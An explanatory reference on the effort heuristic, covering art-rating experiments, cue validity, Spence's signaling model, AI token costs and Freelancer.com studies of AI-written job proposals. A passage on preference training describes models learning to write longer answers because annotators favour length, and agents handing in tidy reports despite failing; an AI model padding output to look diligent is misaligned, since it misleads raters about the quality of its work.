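# When effort stops predicting quality: judging AI work whose production is cheap

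## The effort heuristic and when it is reasonable to rely on it

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging the quality of work by how much effort seems to have gone into it. A poem or painting seems better when people hear that it took longer to make. Psychologists have studied this habit since 2004, mostly with art and other handmade objects. It is also relevant to work by artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems leave a visible record of how much they did, and having them do more now costs very little.

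Suppose a rater, meaning anyone who judges a piece of work, asks two AI agents (language models that can act through software tools) whether a supplier is financially sound. Both reports are four pages long and read well, and the rater isn't an accountant. The interface shows that one agent made 4 tool calls and the other made 140. Many people would trust the 140-call report, which makes some sense because an agent that opened more of the supplier's filings had more chances to catch a problem. But the agent may instead have tried the same broken page ninety times, and the rater can't tell from the count alone which happened.

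A few terms recur in measurements of machine effort. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. A tool call is one action by an AI agent outside its own text, such as opening a file, running a test or searching the web. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's steps on one task, including the responses it received. An attempt is one complete try at a task, and a retry is another attempt at the same task. An effort cue is anything a rater can see and interpret as effort, including tokens, tool calls, attempts, length and time taken.

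Judging a report by the effort that went into it saves the rater work. Shah and Oppenheimer (2008) propose to understand heuristics by how they reduce the work of deciding. They credit Newell and Simon with making the word "heuristic" familiar in psychology, as a name for simple processes that replace complex algorithms. The complex procedure here would be something like the weighted additive rule, in which the rater lists everything that matters about each report, scores each item, multiplies each score by its importance and adds up the results. For the supplier reports, that means checking the figures, looking for missing liabilities and testing the reasoning, which takes hours and some training in accounting. Comparing the two effort figures, 4 and 140, takes a second.

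### What the experiments found

In each of the three founding experiments, published in 2004, Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt kept the object the same and changed only what people heard about the work that went into it.

In the first experiment, participants rated how much they enjoyed a poem and how good it was, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. One randomly chosen group was told that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and the other was told 18 hours. The 18-hour group gave the poem better ratings and estimated a higher price.

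For the next experiment they used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants were told that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half were told the reverse. This is the neatest of the designs, because swapping the hours cancels out whatever people like about either picture. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought that it had. Their price estimates followed the same pattern. Participants who called themselves art experts did not seem to rely on the hours any less than novices did.

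The last experiment tested whether the effect grows when quality is hard to see. Participants rated images of medieval arms and armor. For the final piece, half were told that the blacksmith had spent 110 hours on it and half that he had spent 15. Some saw a sharp image and some a low-resolution one. Those told 110 hours again gave higher ratings, and the difference was larger among people who saw the low-resolution image. They relied more on the reported effort when they could see less of the object itself. Most readers would also find it hard to judge the quality of a report on an unfamiliar company's accounts.

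The participants had no way of knowing that the experimenters had deliberately separated hours from quality, so these results don't show that they were foolish. Outside the laboratory, a smith who spends 110 hours on a breastplate probably does make a better one than a smith who spends 15. The experiments establish that people treat effort as evidence of quality, but experiments of this kind can't establish whether people are right to do so, because that depends on whether smiths who spend longer actually make better armor.

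The finding has held up only in part. In *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated the poem and painting experiments with participants from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They reproduced the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it again on Prolific, a site that recruits research participants, with mixed results. The FORRT replication atlas, a public index of repeated studies, lists no other replication of the 2004 paper, *The effort heuristic*. As far as that index shows, nobody has replicated the armor experiment, which is the basis for the claim that blurriness strengthens the effect.

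A plausible reason the effect held up for the paintings but not for the poem is that people in the painting experiment had two figures to compare, while people in the poem experiment had one. Someone who doesn't know how long a poem takes to write can't easily tell whether 18 hours is a lot, but anyone can see that 26 hours is much more than 4. The replication doesn't prove this explanation. If it's right, the rater with two supplier reports is in the situation where the effect is robust. The rater also sees a gap of 35 to 1, whereas Kruger and his colleagues used gaps between about 4 to 1 and 7 to 1.

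### How fixed the habit is

Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, doubted that people have a fixed rule for judging quality by effort. They tested two everyday beliefs, that good art takes effort and that good art takes talent. They brought one belief to mind either by presenting it directly or, more subtly, by changing whether participants first judged the quality of the work or the artist's talent. Either way, participants inferred high quality from high effort when they had the effort belief in mind, but not when they had the talent belief in mind. Cho and Schwarz conclude that people can build the heuristic on the spot from whichever belief the task brings to mind.

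This gives some hope that raters can drop the rule, but it doesn't show that they can unlearn it, because a prompt may work during an experiment without changing the underlying belief. If the question-order effect that Cho and Schwarz found for art also holds for AI work, reviewers who are first asked on a review form how capable the agent is could reach a different verdict from those who are first asked how good the report is. A reviewer thinking about talent may see 4 tool calls as a sign that the agent knew where to look.

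Effort may even lower people's ratings of a work. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly concerned professional accomplishments. They instead studied everyday creativity, which psychologists call "little-c". Using twenty drawings from an earlier test, they report an "effort-derogation effect" in which, as the name implies, raters marked work down for the effort behind it. The time someone spends on an ordinary drawing may be better evidence about the person than about the drawing.

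All these raters were judging other people's work. When people judge their own, a different process comes in, which psychologists call effort justification. People persuade themselves that something they worked hard for was worth the effort. In an experiment in *Work More, Then Feel More*, 35 participants wrote advertising slogans under either a high-effort or a low-effort condition. The high-effort writers rated their own slogans at 4.84 on average, and the low-effort writers rated theirs at 3.95. Then 24 independent judges scored the two sets at 2.54 and 2.48, a difference well within chance. The study was small, and the gap in self-ratings was only just statistically significant. But unlike the poem and armor studies, it included a check on whether the extra effort had improved the work, and as far as the judges could tell, it hadn't. A user who has spent an evening coaxing an agent through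 repeated retries is in the same position as the slogan writers, and would do well to ask someone else to read the result.

It isn't obvious that any of this should carry over to machines, which don't give up an afternoon to do the work. Sultana, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Struggle Premium*, surveyed 70 university students about creative works by people and by AI, and asked about several signs of effort: videos of the process, records of the time spent, written explanations and visible imperfections. The videos and the time records did most to shape judgments of authenticity and value, while imperfections did little. The students clearly preferred human work, and 72.9% said they would pay more for it. Yet signs of effort improved their view of the AI-generated work as well. This is a survey of students, about art, and what people say they would pay is weak evidence of what they would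 pay. It does suggest that people apply the habit to machine work without first asking whether effort means the same thing there. (The labor illusion, in which people value a service more when they can watch it working, is a close relative.)

### Fit between the rule and its surroundings

In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their research group argue that a rule of thumb is reasonable to the degree that it fits the environment in which someone uses it. They call this fit ecological rationality. A rule that ignores some information can be sensible if the information it uses is good enough and the rest is hard to collect. Such a rule would already be suspect if judgments were assessed only by the laws of logic and probability.

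One difficulty with this view is that someone has to define the environment. The rater's environment might be all written reports, all AI reports, or this one agent's reports on the finances of small suppliers. Effort could be a good guide to quality in one of these and useless in another, so a defender of the heuristic who chooses the environment afterward can justify relying on it in almost any case. The claim that the heuristic fits its environment has content only if someone defines the environment first and then measures the fit.

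That measurement goes back to Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. Brunswik held that people never directly perceive things like the distance of a tree. They infer it from cues, such as whether one object partly hides another, and each cue is right only some of the time. A cue's validity is how closely it tracks the thing that matters, and this is a property of the environment. The validity of an effort cue is therefore how well it separates good work from bad in a given setting, and it can collapse even if the rater's thinking stays the same. Brunswik also objected to experiments that combine cues in ways that rarely occur in the world, and the armor experiment, with its randomly assigned hours, is a fair example.

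Even when people do the work, more activity can indicate better or worse performance, depending on the task. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* (Bianchi, Branchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews how psychologists score creativity. On open-ended tasks, such as thinking up uses for a brick, they give credit for more ideas, on the grounds that first ideas tend to be the least creative and persistence leads to better ones. On closed-ended tasks, which have one correct solution, they count fewer attempts as better performance. A supplier report involves both kinds of task. Finding out whether the company missed a loan payment is closed-ended, so an agent that needed sixty calls to do it was probably searching in the wrong places. Thinking of what might go wrong next year is open-ended, and extra searching may well improve the answer.

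### Putting numbers on the cue

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an effort cue is worth. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose half of all work is good, and that 80% of good work shows high effort, against 30% of bad work. Then the chance that a piece of work is good, once the rater has seen high effort, is

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%.

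Suppose that of 200 reports, 100 are good and 100 are bad. If 80 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones show high effort, then 80 of the 110 reports that show high effort are good. A rater who sees at a glance that a report shows high effort can therefore raise the probability that it is good from 50% to about 73%.

Now suppose that showing effort becomes easy for everyone, and the shares rise to 95% of good work and 90% of bad work. The same sum gives

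(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%.

Good work is as common as it was, and more of it shows high effort than before. The cue failed because bad work caught up. What counts is the ratio between the two shares, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It was about 2.7 in the first setting and is about 1.06 in the second, and a ratio of exactly 1 would mean that the cue carries no information. (For much human work the shares stood well apart because a show of effort cost more than a bad producer cared to pay, which is the idea behind what economists call costly signaling.)

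The ratio can also drop below 1. If high effort shows in 30% of good work and 50% of bad work, seeing it should lower the rater's estimate of the chance that the work is good from 50% to 37.5%. An agent that makes many calls mainly when it is stuck would produce figures like these.

The same assumptions also cover the supplier case, which is a choice between two pieces of work. We can model it with pairs of reports, one good and one bad, drawn independently. Gigerenzer and his colleagues measure a cue's validity on such choices as the proportion of pairs in which it points to the better option, excluding pairs in which the cue is the same for both.

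| | High effort in 80% of good work, 30% of bad | High effort in 95% of good work, 90% of bad |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that high-effort work is good | 73% | 51% |
| Chance that low-effort work is good | 22% | 33% |
| Share of all work that shows low effort | 45% | 7.5% |
| Pairs in which the two reports differ in effort | 62% | 14% |
| Of those pairs, share in which the high-effort report is the good one | 90% | 68% |
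| Right choices overall, with a coin toss when effort is equal | 75% | 52.5% |

Low effort remains a warning sign in the second setting, where nearly all reports show a lot of effort. A report that shows little has only a one in three chance of being good, so a rater could still sensibly use effort to reject such reports. But there are so few of them that in 86% of pairs the two reports look equally laborious, and the rater has to guess at random.

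The reliability of the effort heuristic also depends on how common good work is. If only one report in ten is good, then even with the stronger cue, where 80% of good reports and 30% of bad ones look laborious, a laborious-looking report has only a 23% chance of being good.

A rater who learned the habit in the first setting and applies it in the second will feel 73% sure when they should feel 51% sure. Examining the effort more closely won't reveal the mistake, because the reports look as laborious as good ones always did. The rater has to check afterward which reports were right. For the 140-call report, the rater needs to know how often such agents reach 140 calls when they get a supplier's finances right, and how often they reach it when they get them wrong.

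## Why effort predicts quality when it is costly, and what cheap output changes

Whether 140 tool calls are a good sign depends on why the agent kept going. The same is true of the hours a person spends on a long report. This reference separates three links between effort and quality. The division is this reference's own, but economists and statisticians worked out most of the parts long ago.

The production link is that more work on a task makes the result better. The selection link concerns who does the work. If only able or committed producers find a laborious piece worth making, its existence is evidence about its maker, even if the labor added nothing. The difficulty link makes effort predict failure, because hard tasks draw more effort and also fail more often.

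A rater sees only the combined effect of the links between effort and quality. In human work, more effort presumably went with better quality often enough that people learned to judge by effort, and they never had to know which link was responsible. Knowing this matters more now, because machines can produce work with little effort, which weakens some of the links but not others.

### Effort that improves the work

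Extra work helps only while something is left to fix and the worker can fix it. A second reading of the supplier's accounts may turn up a loan that the first missed, but a tenth reading probably won't. In the slogan experiment, the extra effort made no detectable difference.

Machine work has the same limit. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports how often a coding agent solved five tasks at different settings for "thinking effort", which control how much the model reasons. On one task, an agent that received only the original bug report solved it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort, a very strong link between effort and quality. But with ten more structured descriptions of the same problem, the solve rate was 99.6%, so clear instructions helped as much as extra thinking. Apart from that one case, the agent always or nearly always solved four of the five tasks at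 every setting, so a rater would have learned almost nothing about the quality of that work from seeing a lot of thinking.

Comparisons across many models suggest that the link also varies by subject. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test scores with the cost of running each test. They found that holding the cost of a run fixed cut the rate at which scores rose by about half on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The adjustment made much less difference for software bugs and competition mathematics. These are correlations, and expensive models tend to be larger and to write more, so a user can't infer from them how much a particular model would gain by working longer.

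### Who finds a thorough report worth writing

The selection link comes from the economist Michael Spence. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), he considers an employer who can't observe applicants' productivity but can see their education. In his example, some people have a productivity of 1 and others 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive people y and the more productive people y/2, counting time and strain as well as money. Spence deliberately leaves out the production link by assuming that education makes nobody better at the job.

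Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y\*, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive skip the education if 2 − y\* is less than 1, and the more productive get it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2. At y\* = 1.5, the less productive would keep 0.5 after paying for their education, which is less than the basic wage of 1, while the more productive keep 1.25. The employer can then infer productivity perfectly from education, even though the education taught workers nothing.

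The same reasoning works for reports. Suppose that a verdict of "good" is worth 10 to whoever produces the report, and that a thorough report costs an able producer 4 and a weak one 14. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Able producer | Weak producer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a verdict of "good" | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a thorough report | 4 | 14 |
| Gain minus cost | 6 | −4 |
| Cost after a hundredfold cut | 0.04 | 0.14 |
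| Gain minus cost after the cut | 9.96 | 9.86 |

At the old costs, only the able producer writes the report, so a rater can rely on it without reading past the first page. After the cut, everyone writes it. The report still costs the weak producer three and a half times as much as it costs the able one, but it distinguishes them only when the gain from writing it is larger than the able producer's cost and smaller than the weak producer's. Both costs are now far below the gain of 10.

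Raters could respond by asking for more thorough reports. In Spence's model this works up to a point, because scaling down everyone's costs raises the threshold without abolishing it. If costs rise in proportion to thoroughness, a report a hundred times as thorough would again cost 4 and 14, and any standard between about 71 and 250 times the old one would work. For a four-page supplier report, that means at least 280 pages. Somebody would have to check that those pages contain analysis and not padding, and the cost of the rater's time has not fallen a hundredfold as the cost of writing has.

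Spence also points out that a signal needs enough levels for producers to choose from. If education were available only in amounts of one or three units, three units would not be worthwhile for the more productive group in his example, and one unit wouldn't distinguish them. An AI tool with only a few effort settings could create the same problem, with every setting cheap enough for everyone.

The harder problem is that the costs may stop differing at all. When able and weak producers rent the same model at the same price, a thorough report costs them the same. Spence shows that with equal costs the signal can't carry useful information, yet people may keep acquiring it. If half the applicants are able and half are weak, and the employer pays 1.5 to those who meet a requirement and 1 to those who don't, everyone will meet any requirement that costs less than 0.5. Spence describes this as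 a stable prerequisite that conveys no information, and polished, fully sourced reports could easily become the same kind of prerequisite.

Losing a signal saves the resources that went into signaling. In Spence's example, with equal numbers of more and less productive workers and no signaling, everyone would earn 1.5, which is more than even the productive group keeps when education separates the two. That saving has to be weighed against the value of the sorting that is lost. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies Spence's model to written job proposals. Employers paid a premium for proposals tailored to the job until language models could do the tailoring.

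Spence's employer also gets feedback that many raters of AI work lack. The employer keeps hiring, learns how productive each recruit is and revises any belief that the results contradict. A rater who files the supplier report and never learns whether the supplier went out of business can keep the old belief for years.

### Hard tasks take longer and fail more often

The difficulty link can arise even when producers are honest and capable. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one agent makes 200 runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones, and tends to work longer on the hard ones.

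| | Short runs that succeed | Long runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard tasks | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All tasks | 68 of 100 (68%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs succeed 10 percentage points more often than short runs on both easy and hard tasks, but much less often overall, because most of them are on hard tasks. This is Simpson's paradox. If the long runs had faced the same mix of tasks as the short ones, 78% of them would have succeeded. The harder mix lowers their success rate by 36 points, which outweighs the 10 points gained by working longer.

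Even an agent only slightly inclined to work longer on hard problems would produce this reversal. With the same success rates, long runs succeed less often overall than short ones once more than about 58% of the short runs and fewer than about 42% of the long runs are on easy tasks.

Which figures a rater should use depends on what the rater wants to know. Someone deciding whether to let the agent work longer on a given task should look at the rows for easy and hard tasks, provided that the extra work caused the extra successes. Someone who has a finished report and doesn't know how hard the task was should use the overall figures in the bottom row. The success rate across all 200 runs is 55%, and learning that a run was long should lower that rater's estimate to 42%.

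Figures on machine effort mix the size of the task with the amount of work spent on it. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that part of the rise in models' computation comes from completing larger tasks, which is different from spending more computation on the same task. Only a comparison on the same task can show whether the extra work helped.

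The two supplier reports cover the same company, so the gap between 4 calls and 140 can't be due to one company being harder to investigate. But the same task can be harder for one agent than for another, and the agent that made 140 calls may have been unable to read the filings.

### What cheap output does to each link

Cheap output removes most of the selection link, because everyone can afford the thorough version and it increasingly costs able and weak producers the same. An agent doesn't face the choice Spence's applicants did, because the user or the developer pays for its tool calls. Low effort is still a warning sign, since a person who won't spend a few cents on a proper report probably isn't very committed.

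If producers still differ in effort after the cut, the weaker one may be putting in more. In the example with reports, the weak producer still needs three and a half times as much effort as the able one. If that effort is measured in tokens and both producers now write the report, a rater who compares token counts will find that the weaker producer used more. This couldn't happen before the cut, because the weak producer wrote nothing.

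Extra effort can still improve AI work, up to whatever ceiling the task has, because a model that reasons longer can catch an error it would have missed. But this may be of little use to the rater. Spence remarks that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in it and it may stop working as a signal. Similarly, if a minute of extra reasoning costs a cent and often helps, every sensible user will buy it, and the rater can no longer use the amount of reasoning to tell the reports apart.

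Cheap output doesn't weaken the difficulty link, because tasks don't get easier when tokens get cheaper. It may even make the link more visible. A person who has spent a week on a company's accounts and got nowhere will often give up and hand in nothing, so the rater never sees the failure. An agent that is equally stuck but has a generous budget can use all of it and still hand in four tidy pages, so its failed work reaches the rater.

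These changes can turn the overall correlation negative. In the table of runs, which includes only production and difficulty, long work scores 26 points lower than short work. Suppose human work has the same two links, but the long pieces also come mostly from able people. If that selection raises long work by 40 points relative to short work, long work scores 14 points higher. Without the selection, it scores 26 points lower, even though extra effort improves each piece by the same amount as before. A rater who correctly observes that more work still helps could therefore be wrong to trust the more laborious report.

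### When raters reward the cue

Visible effort can become a weaker cue to quality because raters reward it, as well as because work becomes easier to produce. Once a sign of effort earns money or approval, producers have a reason to supply the sign without improving the work, and they will if that is easier. Employers on Freelancer.com had favored tailored proposals, and in April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that wrote proposals automatically.

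Developers build this kind of reward into chatbots when they train them on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Suppose an annotator can tell which answer is better in 40% of pairs and picks the longer one in the other 60%. If two models are equally good, the wordier one wins 80% of the comparisons, because it wins half of the pairs the annotator can judge and all of the others. Even if the terser model gave the better answer in every pair the annotator could judge, it would lose 60 to 40. Training on these choices would teach a model to write longer answers.

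This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Annotators use a shortcut that once served them well, and training favors the easiest way to satisfy them. The result is still, in effect, a cue manufactured for the rater. It influences annotators most where they are least able to check the work, which is also where the armor experiment found that people relied most on reported effort.

A developer can freely adjust cues such as the length of a model's reasoning. Anthropic, which trains its chatbot Claude partly on preferences, substantially reduced the verbosity of the model's reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. A rater who took long reasoning for diligence would have marked the newer model lower because of a decision about its training.

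### How cheap machine output really is

The hundredfold cut in the example was an assumption, and people who say that machine output is "nearly free" are making a similar one. Token prices give that assumption considerable support. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching particular test scores fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold cut takes about fifteen months. Across all the scores studied, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, though the fastest drops were so recent that it was unclear whether they would last.

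Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) matched about 21,000 posted prices to a scale of model capability and estimated that the price of a token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu estimated no fall in the last seven of those months. Epoch AI's 40-fold figure is larger mostly because it tracks the cheapest model to reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu's index covers cheap and expensive models alike. The average posted price in Zhu's data rose slightly, but buyers gained because better models kept arriving at about the price of the old ones.

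*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a single-author preprint, finds that token prices have fallen roughly 600-fold since 2020 and that the price of economy models has halved about every thirteen months. Flagship prices show almost no steady decline, which Du attributes to models that reason before they answer. These cost 31.5 times as much on average as models that don't.

A user pays for a finished task, though, and the number of tokens in a task can grow faster than their price falls. In data from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose three- to eighteenfold a year. In their example, if prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, the better score costs ten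 times as much. They had too little data on software tasks to establish that the price of a given score had fallen.

Later attempts to price whole tasks are inconclusive. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the underlying estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, so the fall mainly helps people who are content with last year's level. Zhu tried to build an index of the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen, because the token counts all came from one measurement in the summer of 2026.

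Falling costs can also change the effort cue. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million with a newer model in December. The cost fell roughly threefold. A rater who judged effort by tokens would have credited the older model with more than eight times as much effort for the same score.

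A token count doesn't track spending very well, even within one run. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, about 90% of the tokens at the low effort setting were cached input, which is text the model had already processed and is billed at a discount. The model's own output made up under 4% of the tokens but more than half of the bill.

The most ambitious AI runs are too expensive to call "nearly free." Gundlach and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. The description is more accurate when the alternative is paying a person's wages. Redwood Research tested capping AI spending at a fraction of the human cost of a task, from a quarter down to a thirty-second, and reports that progress at a fixed cost was just as fast. The successful runs it counted may make AI look cheaper than it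 is, since models fail at most long tasks and probably succeed on the cheaper ones.

None of this restores the selection link, because a high cost doesn't separate good producers from bad ones unless it differs between them. In the earlier example, a favorable verdict on the report is worth 10. If the report costs every producer 9, they all write it, and if it costs every producer 11, none of them do. The rater learns nothing about ability in either case, although 9 is more than twice what the able producer paid when the signal worked perfectly. Likewise, a $3,000 run costs careless and careful users the same amount, so the expense doesn't distinguish them.

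The price of such a run may still be evidence about the person who paid for it. Someone who spends $3,000 on a question has the money and probably cares about the answer. If careful producers gain more from a good verdict than careless ones do, spending can still distinguish them even though the run costs both the same. But a rater would also expect a large budget and a strong wish to be believed from a supplier with something to hide. A deposit that producers forfeit when their work proves wrong is a better signal, because bad producers should expect to lose it more often.

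## Job applications before and after one-click AI proposals

Two teams of economists have studied an effort cue before and after it became easy to produce, using records from Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. Galdin and Silbert studied coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months of 2023, around the launch of a tool that writes job proposals. Both teams had data that employers didn't, including how long workers spent on their applications and who used the tool.

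### The market and the tool

An employer on Freelancer.com posts a short job description and a price range. Workers apply with a bid (the price they want) and a written proposal. The platform ranks applications mostly by reputation score, which summarizes each worker's past jobs and reviews. The bid and proposal don't affect the ranking. The employer can chat privately with some applicants, which Cui and colleagues count as a callback, and then hires one of them or nobody. After the job, the employer and worker rate each other.

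Employers have to choose quickly. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. In her data with Silbert, over 99.9% of applications came from people who had never worked for that employer.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, the tool drafts a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile, and the worker can edit the draft or send it unchanged. Only workers on the $8.95-a-month Plus plan or a higher one had access. Employers saw neither a worker's plan nor whether the tool had written a proposal, so they could not discount the tool's proposals while still trusting the rest. Any well-tailored proposal might have come from a worker who had read the job description closely or from one who had used the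 tool.

### What a tailored proposal was worth before AI

Galdin and Silbert measure effort as the time between a worker first opening a job post and submitting a proposal. About 70% of applications had usable times, between 4 seconds and 12 minutes. The measure is rough because it includes interruptions, such as phone calls.

To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five covered fit with the job post, such as whether the worker had read its details and understood its goal. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. The researchers gave the five tailoring questions double weight, but set those scores to zero if the proposal was a near-copy of another by the same worker. The total runs from 0 to 18. In a small sample they checked by hand, the model's scores matched a human reader's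 at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by about $26, a large amount for jobs with bids from $30 to $250. Employers valued tailoring much more than polish. When Galdin and Silbert repeated the estimate with only the five tailoring questions, the figure was about $27, and with only the four general ones it was under $7.

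Tailoring also reflected effort. When the same worker doubled the time spent on a proposal, its score rose by about 0.4 points on average. The comparison is within workers because people who write good proposals might simply be slow writers. Tailoring was still a noisy sign of effort, since differences in time accounted for only about 13% of the variation in scores across all proposals.

Among workers who got the job, those who spent twice as long on the proposal were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish with a five-star rating, after Galdin and Silbert controlled for tailoring, reputation, price and country. Controlling for time also removed about two-fifths of the link between tailoring and five-star completion. Tailoring therefore seems to have been useful partly because it indicated how much time the worker had spent, which the employer couldn't observe. These figures cover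 only workers whom employers chose, and an employer who picks someone despite a generic proposal probably has another good reason. Galdin and Silbert argue that their estimates therefore understate the true links.

Time spent on a proposal seems to predict good work mostly through selection. Two minutes spent on a proposal can't do much to improve the website the worker builds later, although reading the job description carefully may prevent a mistake. The time is more likely a sign that the worker is able or wants this particular job.

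Half of the measured proposals took 42 seconds or less, but even that little effort could separate good workers from bad ones because an application was worth so little. In Cui and colleagues' data from before the tool, about 0.6% of bids won the job, and the average winning bid in Galdin and Silbert's sample was about $113. Together, these figures give an expected payment of roughly 67 cents per application, before subtracting anything for doing the job. At that rate, an extra minute of writing is hard to justify, especially for someone who finds it hard to say anything specific about the job.

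### When a click could produce the tailoring

Proposals written with the AI Bid Writer averaged 11.9 on the tailoring scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. The table compares Galdin and Silbert's estimates for the period before ChatGPT with those for jobs posted after late March 2024, when the tool had been available for almost a year. The figures for doubled time are their estimates converted into a more readable form.

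| | Before ChatGPT | After March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score, all proposals | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in the bid that would help as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Cut in the bid that would help as much as one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in tailoring score when the same worker doubles the time | +0.43 | +0.35 without the tool, −0.24 with it |
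| Change in the chance of five-star completion per point of tailoring | +1.6 percentage points | +0.25, not distinguishable from zero |
| Change in the chance of five-star completion when time doubles | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer tended to be less tailored to the job post. The reversal is small, and these proposals still scored higher than the old ones at every level of effort. Galdin and Silbert don't establish what caused the reversal. Workers who took longer may have replaced parts of a draft that closely followed the job post with more general claims about themselves. Or they may have spent longer because the tool had written a bad draft.

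The last two rows of the table matter most for the effort heuristic. The time a worker spent still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers had never been able to see it. They saw tailoring, which had become a weak sign of both the time and the result. A rater who believed that careful applicants do better work would still have been right, but would have chosen badly by using tailored proposals to find them.

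The supplier reports in the invented example all came to look the same, but on Freelancer.com the spread of tailoring scores widened, from a standard deviation of about 3 points to 4.6. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one. The cue failed because the difference didn't help them predict who would do the job well.

### How employers responded

Cui and colleagues studied 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs. They measured tailoring by how many words a proposal shared with the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. This is cruder than having a model judge the fit, because a worker can score well by repeating the employer's phrases. But both measures lead to the same main finding, so it probably doesn't depend on how either team defined tailoring.

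To estimate the tool's effect on proposals, the researchers used difference-in-differences. They calculated how much tailoring changed after the launch among workers with access to the tool, then subtracted the change among workers without access. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. The comparison included only the 18,248 workers who were active both before and after the launch and whose access didn't change in any other way.

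Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. This average is low because it includes the many proposals that workers with access wrote without the tool. For proposals written with it, the estimated increase was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had already tailored their proposals one standard deviation better than average gained about half as much from access as the average worker, so the tool narrowed the gap that employers had been using to tell workers apart.

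OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, so Cui and colleagues have to assume that its effect on the two groups had settled within a month. The groups are also hard to compare, because workers with access sent about 19 bids in each week they were active and the others sent about 2. The tailoring estimate holds up when the groups' trends are allowed to diverge somewhat more after the launch than they had before it. The estimate that access made callbacks 5% more likely is less robust, and they treat it as only suggestive.

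Employers quickly discounted tailoring. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52% after the launch, and the link with job offers disappeared. This part of the study compares the whole market before and after the launch without a control group, so GPT-4 and ordinary use of ChatGPT may have contributed. Galdin and Silbert's estimates over time suggest they did, because the advantage of a tailored proposal started to shrink after ChatGPT's release and shrank further after the platform launched its own tool.

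The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for proposals written without the AI Bid Writer. It fell by 36% for those proposals and by 70% for proposals written with the tool. The larger drop suggests that employers could sometimes recognize the tool's proposals. Some of the workers who didn't use it were no doubt using ChatGPT, but for anyone who still read the post and wrote a specific reply by hand, tailoring helped less than before.

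Among employers who had hired someone in the same fields shortly before the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, compared with 29% among the rest. They can't have learned to discount tailoring mainly from disappointing hires, because most employers on the site hire for one-off projects and the drop appeared within the first month. Cui and colleagues suggest that people who had read the earlier applications were quicker to notice that the new ones were different. Unlike Spence's employer, these employers seem to have changed their minds mostly by looking at the applications. Raters who never find out whether the work was good may be able to do the same, provided they remember what earlier work looked like.

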